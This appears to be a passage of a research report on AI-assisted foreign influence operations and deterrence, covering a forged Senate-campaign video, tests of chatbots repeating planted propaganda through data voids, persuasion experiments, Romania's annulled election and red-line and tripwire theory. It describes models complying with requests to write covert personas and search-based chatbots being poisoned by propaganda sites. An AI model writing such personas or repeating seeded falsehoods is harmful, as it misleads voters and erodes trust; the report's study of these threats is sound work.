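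All eight models are now out of date, and the scores measure whether a model complies, not whether anyone would believe what it writes. The wide range of scores is still informative because an operator can use whichever model complies. Much of what a persona posts, such as a friendly message about rents, breaks no rule, so a model has no reason to refuse to write it.

### The forged Talarico video

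On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X in which a man claiming to be a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, accused him of misconduct. The accusation was false and the video was probably AI-generated. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reported the next day that the real former student said the man in the video was someone else.

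In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US intelligence community's Foreign Malign Influence Center, reported that more than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that had posted it. The network analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, which had spread a very similar accusation against Minnesota's governor, Tim Walz, in the previous election cycle.

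The claim continued to spread after the account was gone. The next morning NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results, although the pages it cited didn't mention the accusation. In September, both companies had announced safeguards for the midterm elections.

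Brandt attributes the failure to a data void, meaning a subject on which little reliable information exists yet. For some hours after a forgery appears, only the forgers and the people sharing it may have written about it, so a chatbot searching the web finds little else. Brandt thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from this without aiming at the chatbots. That would matter to a government trying to judge the attacker's intent, though it makes little difference to a voter who asked a chatbot that morning.

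The case shows that a forged video can reach a large audience before anyone removes it, and that AI tools can then repeat its claim when answering a question. It is much weaker evidence about the video's effect on votes. Some of the 850,000 viewers must have lived outside Texas, and some presumably didn't believe the video. Voters had also seen AI-made attacks on Talarico from within the United States. *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) reported in June that a conservative nonprofit group had released AI-generated advertisements that skewed his words and positions. It would be very difficult to separate the effect of one foreign forgery from that of months of domestic attacks.

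### How often chatbots repeat planted claims

Chatbots usually do better than they did that morning. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard tested six popular chatbots in July on 15 false stories that China, Iran or Russia had spread since December 2025. They asked each chatbot two questions about every story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and were less likely than ordinary search engines to leave a false story completely unchallenged. AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than the search results beneath them, although quality varied a good deal between companies.

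The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a research organization, found much worse results when it asked harder questions. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, on subjects that Kremlin-aligned websites promote and mainstream news outlets ignore. The researchers judged 128 answers from each model that dealt with contested or false claims, and about 70 percent of the answers repeated the claim. When Claude repeated a claim, it presented it as true 28 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for Mistral. The researchers also asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. The answers ranged from a plain yes to a statement that there was no evidence.

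The two tests probably produced different results mostly because they covered different topics. NewsGuard had already written a fact-check of every story in the NPR test, and chatbots with web access could often find some reliable account. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich whom NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools give wrong information more often on topics with many doubtful sources and few reliable ones. An attacker therefore has the most to gain from obscure topics and from the first hours of a new story. The port agreement in the invented case might well be obscure enough, especially if few local newspapers covered it.

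Blocking known propaganda sites may help less than expected. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 of 34 to 1 of 34. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, though the test was too small to be conclusive.

Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that seven leading Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for ten Western ones. This was mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, so they repeated the false claims less than 53 percent of the time.

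These tests also show a limit of counting likes and shares, because an operation can fail with every human audience that EEAS measures and still reach people through a chatbot. Hardly anyone visits the Pravda network's websites, but according to Hanhijärvi, chatbots and Wikipedia articles have cited them. NewsGuard found Copilot citing AmigoNews, a fake English-language news site reportedly controlled by the Chinese government, for the false claim that 8 million people had petitioned to impeach Taiwan's president.

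### Persuasion in experiments

The largest test of persuasion by conversational AI is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in Science in December 2025. They ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, then talked with a model that tried to persuade them. The researchers compared their later ratings with a control group's.

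A conversation with an AI model moved people 41 to 52 percent more than a message of about 200 words written by the same model. The most persuasive setup the researchers could build moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who had initially disagreed. In one experiment, 36 to 42 percent of the conversations' effect remained a month later.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that extra training for persuasion raised a model's effect by as much as 51 percent and better instructions by up to 27 percent, mainly because the models then made more factual claims. The same changes tended to make the models less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point on average. That result should temper the alarm about GoLaxy, whose selling point is personal tailoring, although a company that has followed someone's posts for months may tailor arguments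 better than a model given a few facts about that person in an experiment.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested voters during real campaigns in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature the same month. They randomly assigned participants to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Among 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. The larger shift was about four times the effect earlier researchers had measured for television-style political advertisements. In Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118), the models moved opposing voters by around 10 points. In this study too, the models persuaded mostly with factual claims and evidence,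 some of them false.

The American effect may have been smaller because most people had already made up their minds about Trump and Harris. Lin and colleagues also found large effects on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics, a subject few voters had probably thought much about. Small countries and unfamiliar issues may be easier targets than an American presidential race.

Fewer studies test material from a real state campaign. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a website with ties to Russia before and after its operators adopted AI. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. This combination of higher output and similar persuasiveness fits the pattern that EEAS found across many networks.

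### From a paid conversation to a covert campaign

A 10-point shift in an experiment does not mean that a covert campaign would shift a country by 10 points. The researchers paid people to take part in a conversation, while a covert operator has to find people, get their attention and keep it. Suppose a network of personas draws 1 percent of voters into a real political conversation, moves each of them by 10 points, and 40 percent of that shift lasts until the election. The average across the electorate moves by 0.01 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.04 points, which is 1/250 of the effect in the experiment. If the operator concentrated the same conversations in districts holding a tenth of the voters, the average there would move by 0.4 points. That might matter in a very close race, but these points measure attitudes, and many people who warm slightly to a candidate still vote for the other one.

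Covert material often reaches people it is unlikely to persuade. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) combined survey answers with Twitter data to study exposure to Russia's Internet Research Agency during the 2016 US election. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposures, and the exposures fell mostly on strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. Their study covers one platform and one campaign that predates language models, but it is one of the few that followed the same people through a real operation.

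The experiments could also understate what a campaign can do. Participants in the study by Lin and colleagues knew they were talking with an AI, and might have trusted it more if they had thought it was a neighbor. They had a single conversation, whereas a persona can keep one going for months. People convinced by a campaign can also pass its claims on to friends. The experimental results therefore don't estimate a covert campaign's effect or set an upper limit on it. They do show that text from a language model can change political attitudes when someone reads it attentively, but most covert operators haven't yet found a way to get that attention.

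### What may matter even if votes do not move

A skeptic could conclude that effects on opinion remain unproven. Most of the networks interact largely with their own accounts, chatbots mostly reject well-known falsehoods, and the best study of a real campaign found no effect. Russia plans to spend 146.3 billion roubles (about €1.56 billion) on state-controlled media in 2026, but continued spending does not show that influence operations persuade people, because governments often fund programs that do not work. Operators have also asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which suggests that some of them need to impress their superiors as well as the foreign public.

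Others reply that votes are the wrong measure, and they have good evidence for this in the case of suppression. An operator who wants to silence a critic doesn't have to persuade anyone. According to MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026), Chinese operators used thousands of fake accounts to report dissidents' accounts to the platforms. A forged video can harm a dissident even if few people believe it, since others may keep quiet to avoid the same treatment. EEAS admits that such self-censorship is hard to track. Engagement statistics would miss it altogether, because they can't count posts that people didn't write.

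Access to trusted channels can matter too, because a planted article in a Latin American newspaper or a false claim in Google's AI Overview carries more authority than an anonymous account. The content may also be aimed at people other than voters. EEAS noticed that much of the material attacking the leaders of Moldova and Armenia was in Western European languages rather than Romanian, Armenian or Russian. The aim was apparently to lower those leaders' standing elsewhere in Europe, which a study of Moldovan or Armenian votes would not detect.

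The claim about lost trust is the hardest to assess. EEAS warns that repeated exposure to emotional AI images erodes trust in information itself, and Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia argue that fabricated agreement attacks the way people in democracies work out what is true. Both claims are plausible, but neither paper measures the loss. It would be easy to blame foreign operators for any decline but difficult to show that they caused it, because trust in news and government depends on many other things. Defenders can also reduce trust. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia concede that aggressive removal of content may strengthen conspiracy theories, and a public that constantly hears about fakes may come to doubt genuine recordings.

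The skeptics therefore have the stronger case about opinion, but their critics have the stronger case about suppression. A government that waited for proof of changed votes before responding would miss some of the harm these campaigns do.

### Which quantities in the model should change

In Maass's model, the attacker acts when i + xS > c, and the defender tolerates the act when r > v(i + xR). The evidence best supports the claim that AI lowers c, the cost of each act. Operators produce more content in more languages, and AI models now do some of the writing, translation and account management. Markets for services lower the cost further. EEAS found a single network of fake accounts on X promoting both Chinese Spamouflage posts and Russian Overload videos, apparently for hire. AI lowers the cost of text and images more than the cost of a whole campaign, since China's effort remained "resource-intensive"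 even with AI.

There is no comparable reason to raise i, the influence that each act transfers. Most posts and websites seem to transfer almost none. The experiments justify a higher value only where an operator can get people into long conversations. The Talarico case suggests that a well-timed forgery also warrants a higher value if AI tools repeat it. Applying the most persuasive model's 15.9 points to every fake account would be a mistake.

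The evidence on v, the chance that a response undoes the damage, is mixed and depends on timing. X suspended the account behind the Talarico video only after hundreds of thousands of people had watched it, and the chatbots kept repeating the claim. Early voting had begun, so some people could have voted before they saw a correction. A slow campaign gives defenders more time. After NPR shared its failed queries, Microsoft's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google updated some of its answers. A lower v is therefore reasonable for forgeries close to an election, but not for every act.

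It is less clear that AI reduces xR, the later losses the defender fears. EEAS could not attribute most incidents, which makes it easier for a government to treat each one as isolated. But operators also repeat themselves, which gives defenders a reason to expect more operations. Researchers soon tied the Talarico video to Storm-1516, partly because the group keeps reusing its methods. EEAS also saw the themes and networks from Moldova's 2025 election reappear in material about Armenia, and publicly warned in March 2026 that Armenia's June election would be a target.

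When each act takes so few resources, an attacker can run thousands that barely matter alongside a few that might matter a great deal, such as a forgery released just before a vote. The defender has to tell them apart in time to respond.

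## Where do red lines break down?

A government that draws a red line decides in advance which act it will respond to, so it does not have to judge every act as it happens. The line breaks down when an attacker can get most of what it wants without clearly crossing it. Influence campaigns give an attacker many ways to do that.

### Crises as a search for gaps

*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) describes international crises as contests of maneuver, in which the challenger looks for gains it can take by fait accompli and the defender tries to set red lines that leave none available. A challenger that finds a gap in those red lines can advance without firing first or needing a believable threat. Most theories of crises focus instead on resolve, with each side trying to convince the other that it is willing to fight.

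One of Altman's two case studies is the Berlin blockade, which began in June 1948 when the Soviet Union closed the roads and railways into West Berlin. An armed convoy might have required the United States and Britain to fire first, so they sent supplies by air instead. To stop the supplies, the Soviet Union would then have had to fire first by attacking the planes.

Altman also collected data on every land grab since 1918 and found that two-thirds targeted a geographical gray area, either an island between two countries' core territories or an ambiguous border. Grabs in such places were more likely to succeed without a war. In a later talk, *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, Altman (2018) counted 36 seizures of islands since 1918. Only the Falklands seizure led to war, and no third country ever fired a shot to defend the victim.

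The two-thirds figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all disputed territory consists of such places. If most disputes are about islands and unclear borders, attackers may not be seeking out gray areas. Long series of small land grabs are also rare. Only a few rivalries since 1918 have involved repeated seizures, including those between China and India around 1959 to 1962 and among several claimants in the Spratly Islands.

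A review of Altman's theory in South Asian Voices, an online magazine, objects that the theory works only where the defender is reluctant to use force. In 1999 Pakistani troops secretly crossed the Line of Control in Kashmir and occupied undefended positions near Kargil. India attacked as soon as it discovered them, and Pakistan lost what it had gained. The objection limits the theory's use for India and Pakistan but makes it more relevant to influence operations, since hardly any government would use force over fake accounts.

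### Four weaknesses

In Altman's theory, a red line is vulnerable if it is arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable. There are examples of each weakness in attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

- An arbitrary line sits at a point much like the points on either side of it. A cap on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, is arbitrary in this sense. If a country may run 5,000 of them, one more hardly brings it closer to a bomb, and a government that threatened war over that one would look unreasonable. A ban on all enrichment has a natural boundary at zero.
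- An imprecise line lets the two sides disagree about whether an act has crossed it. In the 1960s Israel promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. When American officials asked in November 1968 what the word meant, Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, suggested that a weapon nobody had tested or announced had not been introduced.
- An incomplete line leaves open another way to the same goal. A line against an Iranian nuclear test would be precise, and other countries could verify it with seismometers, but Iran could build a stockpile of untested bombs without crossing it.
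- An unverifiable line is one that a state can cross without others finding out. Work on a warhead design may need only a few unmarked buildings. Decades later, researchers still disagree about whether Argentina, Australia, Egypt and Taiwan actively pursued a bomb or merely explored the idea.

Fixing one weakness in a red line often creates another. A government worried about untested bombs could forbid a nuclear "capability" instead of a test, but a capability is harder to define and detect. President Obama drew his line at an Iranian weapon, while Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew his at the ability to make one. An article summarized by the Rising Powers Initiative, an academic research program, defended Obama's line, arguing that Iran was very unlikely to build an arsenal without testing it.

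By that argument, a gap matters only if the adversary would use it, so a defender needs to know what the adversary wants. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, similarly criticized early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb for focusing too much on where to draw the line. This reasoning is less useful against influence operations, because an operator with cheap accounts can try every gap and keep using whichever works, while a state takes a large risk by relying on an untested arsenal.

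### "Do not interfere in our elections"

Suppose the smaller state in the invented port case announces this limit before the campaign begins. Its rival still has plenty of room.

"Interfere" is imprecise. For the first six months, the false accounts post mostly about football and rents, and much of what the imitation newspapers publish is accurate. Governments comment openly on each other's elections, and state broadcasters often favor a candidate. If someone exposed the accounts, the large state could say they belonged to private citizens joining a debate.

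The line is also incomplete because it covers only elections. The first two steps end before the campaign starts, and the ambassador's demand comes after the vote. The operator could even leave the election alone and use the same accounts and forgeries to influence a parliamentary vote on the port agreement or a party's choice of leader.

The government could make its line more precise by choosing a number, such as 50 false accounts, but that number would be arbitrary. The operator could run 45 accounts, or run 60 and dare the government to impose sanctions over the extra ten. It could also split 500 accounts among a dozen contractors, so investigators would have to prove that the accounts were part of one operation.

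The forged bribery videos in the third step would break the rule on almost any reading. But the smaller state addressed its warning to a foreign government, which could buy the videos from a commercial firm or pass them to a local activist. If the smaller state needs months to establish who made the videos, the vote will be over before it knows whether its rival crossed the line.

The false polling dates in the fourth step are the hardest to excuse. Anyone can check whether a date is right, and no honest political argument depends on publishing a wrong one. A red line against false voting instructions would therefore be precise and have a natural boundary. It would still be hard to prove who crossed it, and it would not cover the other four steps.

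### How slow campaigns wear a line down

Gradual campaigns also exploit the vague boundary between tolerable and intolerable conduct. Philosophers call this kind of problem the sorites paradox. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, yet removing grains one at a time eventually leaves no heap. Suppose a government accepts that one false account is tolerable, and that adding one more to a tolerable number never makes it intolerable. It must then tolerate 10,000 accounts, since an operator can add them one at a time. That conclusion is absurd, so the second assumption must fail somewhere, but nobody can identify the account at which it fails.

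Governments often deal with vague boundaries by picking a number, but an arbitrary limit is more credible when the response to crossing it is small and automatic. A car at 51 kilometers an hour is barely more dangerous than one at 50, yet drivers accept the limit, partly because fines are small and police can issue them routinely. Expelling diplomats or imposing sanctions also hurts the government that does it, so if the limit were 50 accounts, an attacker would have reason to doubt that the government would respond that way to the 51st.

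A second difficulty is that people get used to each new level and judge the next one against it. Suppose a security service raises the alarm whenever the number of false accounts grows by more than half in a year. An operator who starts with 100 accounts and adds 40 percent every year will have about 538 after five years without setting off the alarm. If the service compared each count with the original 100 instead, it would raise the alarm in the second year, at 196. Chinese flights near Taiwan increased so much that a week in 2024 with as many flights as all of 2019 would have been quieter than usual.

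A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because the number of false accounts found can rise when hostile activity has not. Investigators get better at finding them, and people move to new platforms. A service that compared everything with 2019 would soon raise false alarms, and ministers would learn to ignore them.

A third difficulty arises when allies draw the line in different places. In the port case, suppose the smaller state wants to respond to the imitation newspapers, one ally would act only over the forged videos, and another only over tampering with the count. If sanctions need everyone's agreement, only the most tolerant ally's line matters, and the operator can complete all five steps without reaching it, even if the other two governments have announced clear limits. Obama and Netanyahu could at least argue from a common set of facts about centrifuges and uranium, whereas allies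 judging a covert campaign may also disagree about who is running it.

### Romania's annulled election

In 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election, having decided how much manipulation justified annulment only after the first round was over. Călin Georgescu, an independent nationalist, won that round on November 24 with 22.94 percent of the vote. Polls had put him at about 5 percent, according to *Romania constitutional court annuls presidential election* (2024), an analysis from the Warsaw research institute OSW.

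The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) gives the sequence of events. On November 28 Romania's national defense council announced that it had seen documents indicating cyberattacks by state and non-state actors intended to influence the vote. It added that TikTok had given one candidate massive exposure without labeling the candidate's videos as election material. After a recount, the Constitutional Court confirmed the first-round result on December 2. Two days later the president declassified the intelligence notes behind the council's statement. On December 6, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court acted on its own initiative and unanimously annulled the whole election.

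The court relied mainly on breaches of Romanian election law. Dobrescu (2025), in *Annulment of the electoral process*, lists undisclosed use of digital technology and AI, misuse of social media algorithms, promotional material without legally required labels, and a candidate who declared zero campaign spending. Dobrescu gives no example of what the AI did. Each breach could have occurred without foreign state involvement.

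Romanian officials have been less consistent about Russia's role. Nicușor Dan, who won the repeated election in 2025, gave several accounts of the annulment within a month. On November 10, 2026, he cited financial irregularities, Russian influence and a wider Russian hybrid war (Nunuț, 2026, *Nicușor Dan explică de ce au fost anulate alegerile prezidențiale*). On November 27 he said the election was annulled because of undeclared spending, not Russian influence (Popescu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan*). He clarified the same day that his point was strictly legal and did not rule out Russian attempts at manipulation (ACTMedia, 2026, *Decision to annul elections was not based directly on Russian interference*). On December 3 he said that Georgescu had had connections with Russia and that a forthcoming official report would detail them (Ionescu and Dinu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan*).

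These statements are compatible, since Russia may have interfered even if the court had other grounds for its ruling. But two years after the vote, the presidency had still not published the report meant to settle the matter. Prosecutors opened a criminal case about the annulment in July 2026 after receiving 600 complaints (Marin, 2026, *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal*). In November the nationalist party AUR, which had opposed the ruling from the start, presented a report of more than 400 pages on the annulment (Rachieru, 2026, *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024*).

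Elena Lasconi, the liberal due to face Georgescu in the runoff, called the ruling "trampling on democracy". Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024), a legal commentary published the next day, called the decision extreme and asked what had changed since the court declined to annul the same vote four days earlier. The notes had become public between the two decisions, but the defense council had discussed them before the first. Ragone (2026), in *Preliminary Observations on the Romanian Constitutional Court's Annulment of the First Round*, adds that lawyers had until then understood that the court could not intervene without a complaint.

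The prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, defended the annulment as "the only correct solution" once the notes were public, European Interest reported. Ciolacu had finished third, so a new election gave him another chance. In *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*, the Polish Institute of International Affairs took the case as proof that Russia could and would interfere in Western elections, although it described Russian support for Georgescu only as possible. The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's complaint without deciding whether the annulment was justified, because the right to free elections in the European Convention covers only legislatures, and Romania's president is not part of one.

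Ragone distinguishes three standards for annulling an election, and each would make a different kind of red line.

| Standard | When a court may annul | Difficulty with influence operations |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | A listed irregularity occurred, whatever its effect | An operator could void a vote by breaking the rule on behalf of a candidate it wants to stop |
| Outcome-determinative | The irregularity materially affected the result | Courts could hardly ever prove it, given how little anyone knows about effects on votes |
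| Mixed | The irregularity was severe, even without proof that it changed the result | Nobody knows beforehand how severe is severe enough |

The Romanian ruling seems closest to the mixed standard. The labeling and spending rules existed before the campaign, but neither candidates nor foreign governments could have known that breaking them on this scale would cancel an election, so that threshold could not have deterred anyone in the fall of 2024. The ruling may discourage later campaigns, because a foreign sponsor now knows that a court can take a victory away. This deterrence by denial works only against a sponsor who wants its candidate to win. The ruling harmed the candidates and more than nine million voters, and a sponsor who mainly wanted disorder might have been pleased with the result.

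### Clear lines and deliberate ambiguity

A government that publishes exact limits in advance, as Romania's experience might suggest it should, risks implying that it will tolerate anything short of them. If the smaller state in the port case promised to punish forged videos, its rival could conclude that false accounts and imitation newspapers would go unpunished. A vague limit leaves the attacker unsure what will be punished, and it lets the government overlook a trivial breach without appearing to break its word.

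*Blocking the Breakout*, a paper on Iran from the Washington think tank JINSA, recommended a red line that was "firm but not overly precise", but only once the United States had a clear record of using force against Iranian provocations.

Supporters of clear red lines argue that attackers test unclear ones and allies cannot unite behind them. *The West needs to draw the line on Russian, Chinese grey-zone provocations* (2025), an article from the Australian research institute ASPI, blames Western ambiguity for encouraging Russia and China to keep probing. After Russian drones entered its airspace, Poland invoked the article of the NATO treaty under which members consult one another, but in ASPI's view little followed. ASPI wants governments to stop treating such incursions, deliberate interference with undersea cables, and state-directed attacks on Western soil as ambiguous. These are all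 physical acts, and it is much easier to tell when a drone has crossed a border than when a political argument has become an attack.

Whether ambiguity deters better than a clear red line can depend on where the line would be. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attacker can take up to ten steps and gains 1 from each. The defender will respond at one of these steps, ending the campaign and inflicting a loss of 5, but the attacker does not know which. If the attacker is sure that a response will come and thinks every step equally likely to trigger it, the risk is 1/10 at the first step, then 1/9, then 1/8, and so on as steps pass without a response. At the sixth step the risk reaches 1/5, so the expected loss equals the gain and the attacker has no reason to continue. Ambiguity therefore limits the attacker to five steps, fewer than the seven that a clear, believable line at the eighth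 step would allow, but more than the two that such a line at the third would allow.

Now suppose the attacker thinks there is an even chance that the defender will never respond. The risk of a response starts at 1/20 and reaches only 1/11 by the tenth step, because each step that draws no response makit more likely that there is no line. The expected punishment never rises above about 0.45, so the attacker takes all ten steps. Ambiguity about where the line is can deter an attacker, but it may not if the attacker also doubts that a line exists. JINSA's argument therefore depends mostly on its condition about a record of past responses. Few governments have such a record against influence operations, and cheap, deniable accounts let an attacker probe at little risk.

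A government can also be clear about the limit and vague about the response. The smaller state could name false voting instructions as unacceptable and say that other deceptive acts may also bring consequences, without specifying what any of the consequences would be. This seems better suited to slow campaigns than either extreme, because allies would have at least one act to agree on beforehand and the attacker would have no assurance that lesser acts will go unpunished. It would not remove the other weaknesses. Altman warns that a clear declared policy "is no panacea", and clear wording does not help identify who is behind an anonymous account.

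### Limits that move

Some critics reject the "red line" metaphor because it suggests a fixed limit and an automatic response, when governments decide each time what they are willing to do. In August 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. A year later the Syrian government killed hundreds of civilians with sarin, and the United States did not carry out a military strike. On this view, a government should spend less effort locating a rival's limits and more on changing what the rival expects to lose by its choices. States can also gain by bluffing about red lines, since they can call almost anything unacceptable and see who holds back.

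Russia's threats over Ukraine are the usual example. Western governments supplied tanks, F-16s and missiles despite repeated nuclear warnings. Some commentators, and President Volodymyr Zelensky, concluded that the United States and its allies could do almost anything without fear of escalation. Defense Priorities disputed that conclusion in 2024. A limit that has moved several times may still exist, and the example with ten steps shows how easily an attacker can conclude that it does not after a run of steps that draw no response.

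The criticism is most persuasive against attempts to predict a rival's behavior from its declared lines. It applies less to a defender who uses a line to warn others, provided the line stays fixed long enough to influence their plans. The American Interest's *Why "Red Lines" Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* argues that governments lost credibility by constantly shifting their lines over Iran's nuclear program. In Romania, the same court reached opposite decisions about the same vote within four days. A government can make its own limit harder to move by writing it into law or committing to a response in advance, but it may then have to respond when it would rather not.

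## Can tripwires stop small steps?

A tripwire can stop a small step if the attacker cannot take that step without triggering a response. It does much less against an attacker who can avoid it, which is usually possible in influence operations.

A fait accompli normally leaves the defender to start any confrontation, but if soldiers already stand on the disputed ground, the attacker has to start it by attacking them. Maass's model shows what this adds. Without a tripwire, the defender accepts a step when r > v(i + xR). A tripwire makes inaction costly too, perhaps through public anger over dead soldiers or a loss of trust among allies. If that cost is w, the defender accepts the step only when

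r > v(i + xR) + w.

In the earlier ten-step example, the defender would lose 6 by retaliating and avoid an average loss of only 1 if the attacker wanted a single step. With w above 5, the defender would retaliate even against that attacker. It would no longer have to guess whether the step was part of a larger plan, an uncertainty that salami tactics exploit. Scholars disagree about how large w is and whether attackers take it into account.

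### What the Berlin garrison did not prevent

Supporters of tripwires usually cite the Allied garrison in West Berlin, which the Soviet army never attacked. Schelling thought the city was too small for the Western powers to ignore even minor encroachments. The garrison therefore guarded a clear boundary that nobody could have crossed in force by accident.

Soviet leaders put pressure on West Berlin without attacking the Western garrison. The troops were already there when the blockade began in 1948. *The Berlin Deadline Crisis, 1958-1959* (George and Smoke, 1974) describes how Soviet harassment of Western access continued through the 1950s. In August 1961, East Germany closed the border around West Berlin from its own side and left the Western soldiers alone.

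Brodie, in a RAND memorandum for the US Air Force, took the Berlin blockade and the later probes of 1958 and 1961 as evidence that the Soviet Union was reluctant to push too hard, which fits the view that small hostile acts can be a sign of successful deterrence. But *The Truth About Tripwires* (Reiter and Poast, 2021) doubts that the West Berlin garrison was the reason for Soviet restraint. Archives opened since Schelling wrote indicate that neither Stalin in 1948 nor Khrushchev later intended to invade West Berlin. East German and Soviet officials did not discuss an invasion even as a contingency. When Warsaw Pact officials discussed military matters in the summer of 1961, they debated whether their own forces could deter NATO.

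The archives make it very unlikely that the Western garrison in Berlin stopped a planned attack. They cannot show whether Soviet leaders would have considered attacking if the city had been undefended, since governments may not discuss an option they have long thought too dangerous. The evidence about smaller steps is clearer, because the blockade, the harassment and the border closure all happened with the garrison in place.

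### The dispute over small forces

In his 2018 talk, Altman called tripwires "often the best policy tool" for deterring faits accomplis. A state that grabs a small piece of land is betting that the victim will not fight for it, and that bet is much worse if it has to kill soldiers to take the land. Altman considered Japan's lack of troops on the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims, a serious vulnerability. But he warned that sending a tripwire force can be a provocation, and even a fait accompli itself. He added that an ally's troops may not be enough, and that American troops may not be worth the risks and costs.

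Data on past land grabs give this view some support. *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* (Colas, 2022) cites Altman's finding that most faits accomplis since 1990 took place in territory without a garrison. Troops may have deterred attacks elsewhere, but the same pattern could also appear if countries station troops in the places they value most and leave empty the places they are least likely to fight for.

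Reiter and Poast make two objections to small forces. The first is that soldiers' deaths do not reliably commit a government to fight. The American public did not demand a wider intervention after American peacekeepers died in Beirut in 1983 or Mogadishu in 1993, and the United States eventually withdrew from both places. In October 1941 German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 Americans, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent.

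Their second objection is that an attacker may expect to win before reinforcements arrive. Once it holds the ground, it can fortify it and make intervention harder. Korea is their main example. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there were as many as 20,000, and he put the South Korean army at 60,000. Stalin declined. By September North Korea estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, insisting that it be quick so that the Americans would "not have time to come to their senses".

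The United States did enter the war within days of the invasion in June, as the small force was meant to signal it would, but the force still failed to deter the attack. According to Reiter and Poast, Stalin worried about intervention throughout but expected North Korea to win first. They do not claim that the troop reduction alone was enough to cause the war. Stalin also saw political advantages in the war, such as keeping China from challenging Soviet leadership of the communist world.

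The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of attack. Kim wanted all of South Korea and had already decided to fight for it. Altman is concerned with states that want a limited gain without a war, which have more reason to avoid killing foreign soldiers. A small force could be a poor defense against invasion and still deter a state from taking an uninhabited island.

Other research is also divided. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that nationalism makes it hard for a government to abandon even a small force, so sending one commits the government to backing it. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani, 2017) used data since the Second World War and found that deterrence held better when more of America's military capabilities were on an ally's territory, and failed more often when more of them were only nearby. This supports putting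 troops in the country concerned, but does not show how many are enough.

In *Salami Tactics*, Maass prefers forces that strengthen local defense to those that only signal a later intervention, because he doubts that a defender will want to go to war over a peripheral interest once the attacker has taken it. Forces that can hold the ground make the first move harder, whether or not the defender would go to war later. They also cost more, and Maass admits that governments may not want to pay for them in places of secondary importance, where salami tactics are most likely.

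Larger forces are also less useful against slow campaigns. They are valuable partly because they delay an attacker, but Reiter and Poast concede that delay may not deter one who is in no hurry. North Vietnam was willing to fight for many years despite the American troops in the South. A government that runs false personas over several years is similarly patient.

### Do casualties make the public want to fight?

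Survey experiments test one part of the theory, the claim that harm to a tripwire force makes the public more willing to fight. Researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of an imaginary crisis, then compare the groups' answers.

| Researchers | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tomz | Whether 20 Americans died in the initial fighting before the president failed to carry out a threat against an invader | Americans disapproved of the president more when there were deaths |
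| Davies and Johns | Whether four British combat pilots died before the prime minister failed to act against terrorists holding British soldiers | Britons disapproved of the prime minister more when there were deaths |
| Musgrave and Ward | Whether an attacker struck American troops deployed overseas | Support for escalation rose only modestly |

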